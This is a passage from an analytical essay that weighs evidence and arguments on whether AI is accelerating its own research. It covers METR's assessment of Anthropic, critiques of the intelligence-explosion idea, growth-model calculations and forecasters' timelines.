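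Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, disputes the common assumption that AI will surpass people in every field soon after it automates AI research. Reed's argument allows for a dramatic explosion in AI research, but the resulting systems might still be ordinary or poor at work with slow or unclear feedback. Patel replies that much better AI researchers would find ways to make AI learn more as people do, which would improve its abilities generally. The past success of general methods makes this plausible, but nobody has shown that the same approach will produce the missing abilities.

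#### The "self" in self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. A model that writes code for its successor does not choose everything else the successor needs. Someone or something has to decide which changes count as improvements, and Salvaggio argues that a system can improve itself only as well as its automatic signals replace human judgement. If many copies of one model generate the ideas and similar models judge them, the system may keep returning to the same kinds of idea.

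Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents investigated the questions without seeing the papers, and the human researchers then graded the work. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. They also used feedback poorly and kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

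The question about the "self" does not by itself count against an explosion, because the feedback loop includes the whole process of building AI, with its chips, data, code and staff. No single model has to improve itself in isolation. But if people still have to provide the judgement, that limits the speed-up, like any other task AI can't yet automate.

The experiment is useful evidence that such a task existed in the summer of 2026, but it gives little indication of how long that will last. A choice of research question is harder to check automatically than code, but a company can wait to see which choices led to better models and train on the results. That feedback is slow and expensive, so research judgement could be one of the last things to be automated.

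### Arguments from principle

Some critics reject the idea of an explosion for reasons that don't depend on what current AI systems can do. The best known is the AI researcher François Chollet, who published *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017 while working at Google.

Chollet argued that intelligence is always specialized. A human brain is good at human problems, and no system is good at all possible problems. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no method does better than random guessing when results are averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replied the same year that this average is irrelevant, because AI only has to deal with the world we live in. That world has many regularities, which people already use to outperform chimpanzees at a huge range of tasks. The reply is right about the theorem, though it leaves open how far above human level an AI system could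 go.

Chollet also argued that people achieve most of what they do through civilization. A brilliant person alone on an island would invent very little, and someone with an exceptionally high IQ usually doesn't solve exceptional problems, so making one mind smarter would not be enough. This is similar to Hanson's case against a lone project that outgrows the world. It works well against that idea, but less well against an AI company that has access to most published knowledge and can run millions of researchers who share their results.

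Chollet's most important argument was that self-improving systems already exist and don't explode. Science, for example, produces tools that help scientists do more science, yet Chollet thought it progressed roughly linearly while the resources going into it grew exponentially. The effort needed for the next discovery seems to grow as fast as the tools improve.

That is a serious warning about diminishing returns, but science so far has lacked one part of the loop, because better tools don't directly produce more scientists. After full automation, better AI software would produce more artificial researchers on the same chips, and whether that was enough to overcome diminishing returns would depend on r. Chollet's examples suggest that r could easily be below 1, but they can't show that it is for AI software.

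The philosopher David Thorstad made a more systematic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He attacks a strong version of the hypothesis, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that the classic arguments of Good and later writers don't supply it. He then gives reasons to expect growth to slow, including that ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any exponential trend. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

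Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion. Good's argument does not establish that machines would improve at an accelerating rate, and the later estimates of r are too uncertain to establish it. Thorstad's chess example is weaker, because linear gains in Elo ratings mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. Physical limits also matter less for a shorter explosion, since software could make five or ten years' worth of progress in a few months before reaching its limits. Thorstad's arguments are therefore more effective against unlimited or very long acceleration than against brief acceleration.

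### Is the loop strong enough?

Other critics accept that AI already helps to improve AI but argue that the help is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects a year or more of rapid progress as coding assistants make AI research easier, but no fast takeoff, because friction and complexity would cancel out much of the gain. Lambert accepts claims about where AI is heading but disputes claims about how fast and how far it will go, a distinction that Williams (2026) draws in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*.

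Naam (2026), a futurist and science fiction writer, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. He expects AI to progress very quickly compared with almost any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion soon. He says that he could be wrong and that researchers need better data.

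Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's reasons for thinking the loop could slow or stop. So far, AI can automate only short pieces of AI research. Each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also sees no sign that progress has begun to accelerate.

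The first reason is about what AI can do now, so it could be correct today and out of date within a year or two. It is relevant to when the loop might close, but has little bearing on how fast progress would be afterwards. The second and third reasons are more important because they could still hold after full automation. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support them. According to Smith, they find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But both findings can be true even if r is above 1.

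Even sceptics disagree about Naam's last reason, since Garicano and Imas find that AI progress has accelerated. METR, which studied Anthropic with access to its internal data, guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration there.

The figure of five to ten times is also much higher than the work of Cunningham and colleagues implies. They roughly estimate that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9 percent. The gain needed is 15 percent if r is 1, so the loop would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

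If the loop has to become ten times stronger to sustain itself, AI could do much more of the research than it does now and still fall short. If it only has to become 1.7 times stronger, a moderate increase in how much AI helps researchers could be enough. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the lower figure, think the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

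## Has the acceleration begun?

Finding out whether AI already speeds up its own development requires data that AI companies mostly keep private. Several companies released or shared some of it in the second half of 2026. Anthropic went furthest by letting METR study its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far on whether progress has sped up and why.

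### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

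The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so the last year brought nearly two years of progress at the old pace.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
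| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would be no surprise |

The last row also draws on evidence that METR could not publish, and the team was not unanimous about it.

The interval in the first row is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. That assumption matters a great deal because it affects whether going from 95 to 98 percent on an easy test counts as a bigger step than going from 20 to 30 percent on a hard one. Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of its benchmarks, which makes such comparisons harder. Most of the alternatives METR tried fit the data about equally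 well, so the scores alone can't rule out an acceleration as small as 1.1.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise is only catching up. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their earlier models look better than they were and Anthropic's recent gains look smaller. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which makes its later pace look faster.

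All these figures are about tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. An earlier METR research note, from March 2026, reports that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a widely used automatic test. An AI system can therefore get much better at passing tests without becoming more useful to the same degree.

### A steeper line or a single jump

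The scores of Anthropic's public models could also be explained by a single jump from one exceptional model, Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, while the pace otherwise stayed the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Those models kept improving after the jump, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

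The unreleased models make a jump alone unlikely, but a jump may still be part of the explanation. LessWrong user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A single jump at Mythos followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits the points quite well. If the steeper line starts ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to put the new model to use, it is 1.69 times as steep. In both versions progress has sped up, but by less than METR's main estimate. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached double.

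More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. Epoch AI notes that this can happen when analysts carry the best score forward from one release to the next. In one version of its own analysis, it avoids the problem by drawing a sloping line between record-setting models. A straight line fitted through the scores, like METR's, should be less affected.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine the two estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and conclude that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Before the assessment came out, even their most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4 percent chance of that much acceleration by November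 2026.

The 80 percent figure is a judgement, and a harder one than the judgement about pace. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration started. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that programming a single idea could once take two days, so some experiments never got done, and that staff now test many more with AI help. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

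The researchers' accounts mostly describe AI helping people rather than replacing them. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life".

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check.

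Outsiders can redraw the benchmark graph, as dprkay did, but they can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

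### From double the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

1. AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. That takes algorithmic progress about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
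2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the company goes on hiring at about its old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the labour uplift may have to be about tenfold.

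A tenfold uplift is like giving every researcher ten working days for each day that passes. Cotra stresses that this is not the same as having ten times as many staff, because people in a larger team duplicate work and wait for one another.

The first step holds up well. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow fourfold a year, so that each supplies half of all progress. To double the overall rate of progress without faster compute growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for all stages of training, they already supply more than half of progress and have to speed up only 2.6-fold. Both calculations assume that equal percentage gains in compute or efficiency always add the same number of points to the index.

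The second step is less secure. If labour counts for a third of research effort, the uplift has to be the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, but if it counts for two-thirds, about 3 to 5 times is enough. If compute for experiments is a hard bottleneck, no amount of labour could have produced the speed-up. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that progress roughly doubled through extra labour without running out of compute, which rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck view. That inference is fair if AI caused most of the acceleration.

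The third step affects the answer most. Suppose algorithms normally become three times more efficient each year, and have improved at double that pace for six months. They are then 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If r is 1, research effort has to be 1.7 times larger to make up for the harder problems that remain. That takes three times as much labour, so the fourfold uplift from the second step becomes twelvefold. If the pace has instead tripled for those six months, a ninefold uplift becomes 81-fold, which is hard to believe. Either the true speed-up is near the bottom of Cotra's range, or it is very recent, or the difficulty of finding improvements rises more slowly than an r of 1 implies.

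Cotra notes that tenfold is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. In October they reported that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. But they reported this by voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of their own speed-up. According to the AI Futures Project, an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 found an average uplift of 4, while a METR study measured only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its own numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. The polls therefore only weakly support Cotra's figure.

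Cotra's general point, that a large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in progress, still stands. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, put the speed-up at the leading companies at 1.6 for engineering but only about 1.15 for overall progress. Applying Cotra's first two steps to the 1.6 gives almost the same result. Its square root is 1.26, and if algorithms supply half of progress, overall progress speeds up by about 13 percent.

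### Below the threshold, perhaps not for long

A doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, which would continue even if the company added no researchers or chips. Multiplying the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use gives the strength of the loop. With an r of 1, a 9 percent gain in research productivity per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 points per 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, the strength is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining at a strength of 1, which would require a productivity gain of about 15 percent per point with the other figures unchanged.

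If researchers find a 10 percent gain in efficiency by themselves, a loop with a strength of 0.6 eventually raises it to about 25 percent, as AI's improved help adds 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on. While a company keeps adding staff and chips, such a loop can make algorithms improve about two and a half times as fast as they otherwise would. This is close to the speed-up Cotra infers for Anthropic. METR's finding is therefore what one might expect from a loop still well below the threshold.

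Newer figures don't clearly put the loop above it either. On METR's trend line, Anthropic's score rises by about 29 points a year. If labour makes up half of research effort, a tenfold labour uplift multiplies research effort by about 3.2. If all of that increase came during the last year, each point raised research effort by about 4 percent, or about 8 percent if it all came in the last six months. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic's points may not be the same size as Epoch's. Lifland and colleagues argue that each point must recently have added more than the one before, and Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising.

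The threshold is no more certain than r. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of tripling, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, which current systems would already have passed. If efficiency only doubles each year, r is about 0.6 and the threshold is about 24 percent. Published estimates cover this whole range. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is one of the numbers Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to publish, and Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on it.

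Even a loop above the threshold might speed up only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities are enough to keep the loop going. If broad abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, AI research could accelerate while most other work kept changing at its old pace.

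### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic says that the share of its research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. That is a very fast change, but it can't explain a tenfold uplift. Even if that 26 percent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, researchers would work only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of any large uplift has to come from the other 74 percent, where people still supervise AI closely or do the work themselves.

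Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. *When AI builds itself*, the source of this figure, says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The uplift should be well below eightfold, because code that takes little effort to produce tends to be worth less.

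Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has made the company's progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra reads the November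 assessment as showing that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration as well.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report from September 2026 includes a graph of how much its researchers spend on AI. As dprkay reads it, spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. This shows that researchers find the systems worth using heavily, but the graph doesn't show how much research the spending produces. Spending also can't keep doubling this quickly. Five more doublings at that rate would take about six months and bring it to $240,000 a day for each such researcher. dprkay suspects that the true cost to OpenAI is about a tenth of the listed price, which would allow only about three additional doublings.

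By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment.

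At the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, seemed to contradict this. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The two statements are compatible, because if improvements are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be responsible for a large part of each gain without any acceleration. Things may also have changed between the two statements, or an interview about a successful product may have been less careful than a technical report.

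The difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is a good reason not to treat METR's estimate as the pace of the whole industry. AI may help more at a company that uses it more heavily or has better coding models. Each company also uses its own index, which could account for some of the difference.

### Pretraining loss and new discoveries

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, because nobody has to decide which tasks to include or how hard they are. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its record of this loss over several years, measured on its own code.

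METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it, would suggest a slowdown if compute grew steadily and methods stayed the same. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute removes 10 percent of the loss that training can still remove, that loss falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, with each step smaller than the last.

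This is important evidence because it comes from a second company and doesn't depend on Anthropic's index. But loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean AI's abilities are improving seven times faster, since nobody knows exactly how one translates into the other. OpenAI's code may also not be typical of other text. The period since early 2026 is short enough that one or two big changes in method or data could explain most of the fall, and we can't tell from the record whether people or AI systems found them. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which suggests it expects most of AI's contribution to come later.

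In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, a METR note from August, Cunningham and Rush (2026) use public records to ask whether language models have raised the rate of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. A discovery is harder to fake than a benchmark score, because nobody knew the answer beforehand. But counting discoveries is a poor way to measure acceleration in AI itself, because an AI system that improves at a steady pace will solve no open problems for years and then many in a short time, once it reaches the level that the easier ones require. Algorithms are the most relevant of the three fields to the feedback loop, but AI companies have strong commercial reasons to keep their best algorithms secret.

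### One doubling or a compounding loop

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress, the doubling could fade, last or grow. The table uses the growth model to compare these outcomes. It assumes that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both normally triple every year, that λ and β are both 1, that AI doubles research effort overnight, and that the company keeps adding staff and chips as before. It gives the pace of algorithmic progress after the doubling, relative to the old pace.

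| Time since the doubling | AI's help stays the same | Loop strength 0.6 | Loop strength 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 6 months | 1.4× | 2.2× | 4.1× |
| 1 year | 1.2× | 2.3× | 10× |

If AI's help never increases, the easy improvements run out sooner and most of the speed-up is gone within a year. With a loop strength of 0.6, each improvement in AI makes it more helpful, and the pace settles at about 2.5 times the old one. That pace would fall again if the company stopped adding staff and chips. With a loop strength of 1.1, the pace would keep rising even if the company stopped adding them. The pace in the last column is unrealistically fast because the model leaves out bottlenecks and the months it takes to train each new system.

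METR's finding counts against the first column, provided that AI caused most of the acceleration for most of the year, but it isn't yet enough to distinguish the other two. If dprkay is right that the pace rose from about 1.5 to about 2 during 2026, the loop could be below the threshold and still settling, or it could have just passed the threshold. Another year of similar measurements would make it much easier to tell which, especially if they also showed how much of the change came from additional staff and chips.

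Davidson considers what the assessment shows about each link in the loop. More capable AI has to provide more research labour, more labour has to increase total research effort, and more effort has to produce more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he previously believed. He thinks the second is stronger too, but compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some algorithms may improve only when training runs get larger. He thinks the third is only a little stronger. He concludes that the assessment is strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, and that whether it would "still could go either way".

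Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details.

A loop can also pass the threshold and later drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause what they call growth spurts, because it will help with some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI reduces that process's compute to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that already gets 50 percent of the possible performance out of a chip can only become twice as fast. A company could therefore have several quarters of self-sustaining acceleration and then slow down until AI learned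 to improve the parts it couldn't help with before.

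## How soon do forecasters expect it?

Several forecasters responded within days to METR's assessment of Anthropic by moving their dates earlier. Their new dates are hard to compare because they refer to different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people might mean, from the arrival of an AI system with some particular ability through to human extinction.

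The AI Futures Project, whose staff co-wrote *AI 2027*, has the clearest definitions. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. This is close to full automation of AI research. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every mental task.

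On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that unlikely. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, has moved to dates almost as early as those of Lifland and colleagues. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as a target, rather than a forecast, for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

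Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gives a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Legg's term means an AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can.

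| Event | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | Lifland and colleagues | Probably 2027 |
| | Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; no near-miss by the end of 2028 would be a surprise |
| AI as good as the best human AI researchers | Patel | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Human-level AI | Legg ("Minimal AGI") | 65% before 2028 |
| | Hassabis (full human range) | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
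| AI as good as or better than top experts in nearly everything | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| | Patel | By 2030, perhaps in 2027 |
| | Tadepalli | Unlikely before 2028 |

Legg and Hassabis may disagree less than their dates suggest, since matching a typical person is much easier than matching the full human range. Hassabis's forecast has also changed little. In April 2025, *AI 2027* listed him among those who predicted AGI within five years, or by spring 2030. The latest date in his new forecast is about six months earlier.

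### Extending the time horizon

Many forecasts start from METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Skilled people did a set of mostly software tasks, which took them anywhere from seconds to many hours.
2. AI models attempted the same tasks.
3. For each model, METR fitted a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and took the length at which that chance is 50 percent as the model's horizon.
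4. METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates to see how quickly they doubled.

The length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. At that pace, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, around the middle of 2029.

Progress has since been faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new and harder tasks. A month-long task is 6.2 times as long, or 2.63 doublings, which would take nine and a half months at that rate. The table applies the same calculation to longer tasks and slower doubling, starting from 27 hours on 20 November 2026.

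| Length of task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| Six months (1,000 hours) | 5.2 | June 2028 | January 2029 | December 2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | June 2029 | July 2030 |

Chan and colleagues project that AI will automate months-long projects by mid-2028, which fits the column for a 3.6-month doubling time. If the doubling time returned to seven months, AI would automate six-month projects a year and a half later.

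Mistakes in measuring today's horizon matter less than mistakes in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings, so it would move every date in the 3.6-month column by only about four months.

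The doubling time could also keep shrinking. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026) gives a common argument for this: an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, AI would reach six-month projects in about 15 months instead of 19. A reader replied that junior programmers who can handle a task of several weeks can't necessarily lead a project of several years. This is a good objection, because long projects need some skills that short ones never test.

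#### What the horizon leaves out

A system that fails half the time is of limited use without supervision. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50 percent success but only one hour at 80 percent. At the current pace, the 80 percent horizon would take 3.8 doublings, or almost 14 months, to reach 14 hours. Part of the gap may come from the choice of curve, since METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend from models released up to April 2026 and projects that AI will reach 80 percent success on month-long tasks between September 2028 and August 2030.

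Human times for the longest tasks are often guesses. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI, so models passed through that range quickly without having to improve much. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it is not a reason to expect a slowdown now, since today's best models are far beyond that range.

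The tasks also lack complications found in most work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that they don't involve limited resources, missing information or coordination among several agents. METR's November update added tasks that require more judgement, and AI did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could therefore reach a six-month horizon on METR's software tasks and still be unable to run a research programme for six months.

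### Superintelligence within a year

Cotra extrapolates from the acceleration at Anthropic and gets an earlier date than the time horizon implies. If AI already makes researchers about ten times faster, better AI should make them faster still, so they will improve AI sooner. Cotra writes that if this compounds, the "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year.

Such a date could come about if, for example, the pace of progress doubled each time AI gained what used to be a year's worth of ability. Anthropic's pace is now about twice the old one, so the next year's worth would take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. However many of these steps there were, they would all fit into one year. If the pace doubled only after every two years' worth of progress, they would all fit into two years. Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress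 in the year its pace doubled, which fits the slower version better. If each doubling of the pace needed twice as much progress as the last, every doubling would take equally long and there would be no runaway.

Nobody has seen enough doublings of the pace to know which pattern holds. The extrapolation also relies on about a year of heavily redacted data from one company. The extrapolation is a reason to take 2027 seriously, but a weak basis for a central forecast.

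Lifland and colleagues tried several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research work done by AI | Late 2027 |
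| Extending Anthropic staff's reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods didn't rely so heavily on the same data from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's contribution to it, several of the dates are too early. The February date is the least convincing because it comes from a small and unusual set of simulations. The model had assigned a very low probability to such a large speed-up by November. The date is later when those simulations must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

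Mowshowitz quotes Todd's version of the fourth method, in which AI leads most research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. AI's share rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in about six months. The problem with this method is that companies can be expected to automate the easiest work first, so the last few percent could take longer than the first 90.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

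Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, was one of the better-known people with longer timelines. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 or even in 2027.

Patel cites the acceleration at AI companies as one reason, but argues mostly from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours by trying ideas very persistently and connecting results from different fields. Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without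 being able to do either.

Patel then argues that this kind of ability matters even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so they value a good new concept more than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and they can use a method that works even if nobody can explain it. Persistent search may also be enough to find many advances. Patel cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its main ingredients were already known.

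This is a strong argument that AI research does not need genius, but a weaker one about how soon an intelligence explosion could happen. An AI can check and discard thousands of failed proofs with little computation, but many ideas about training have to be tested in experiments on scarce chips. AI could therefore be as good at AI research as it is at mathematics and still make slower progress in AI research.

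### The case for a longer wait

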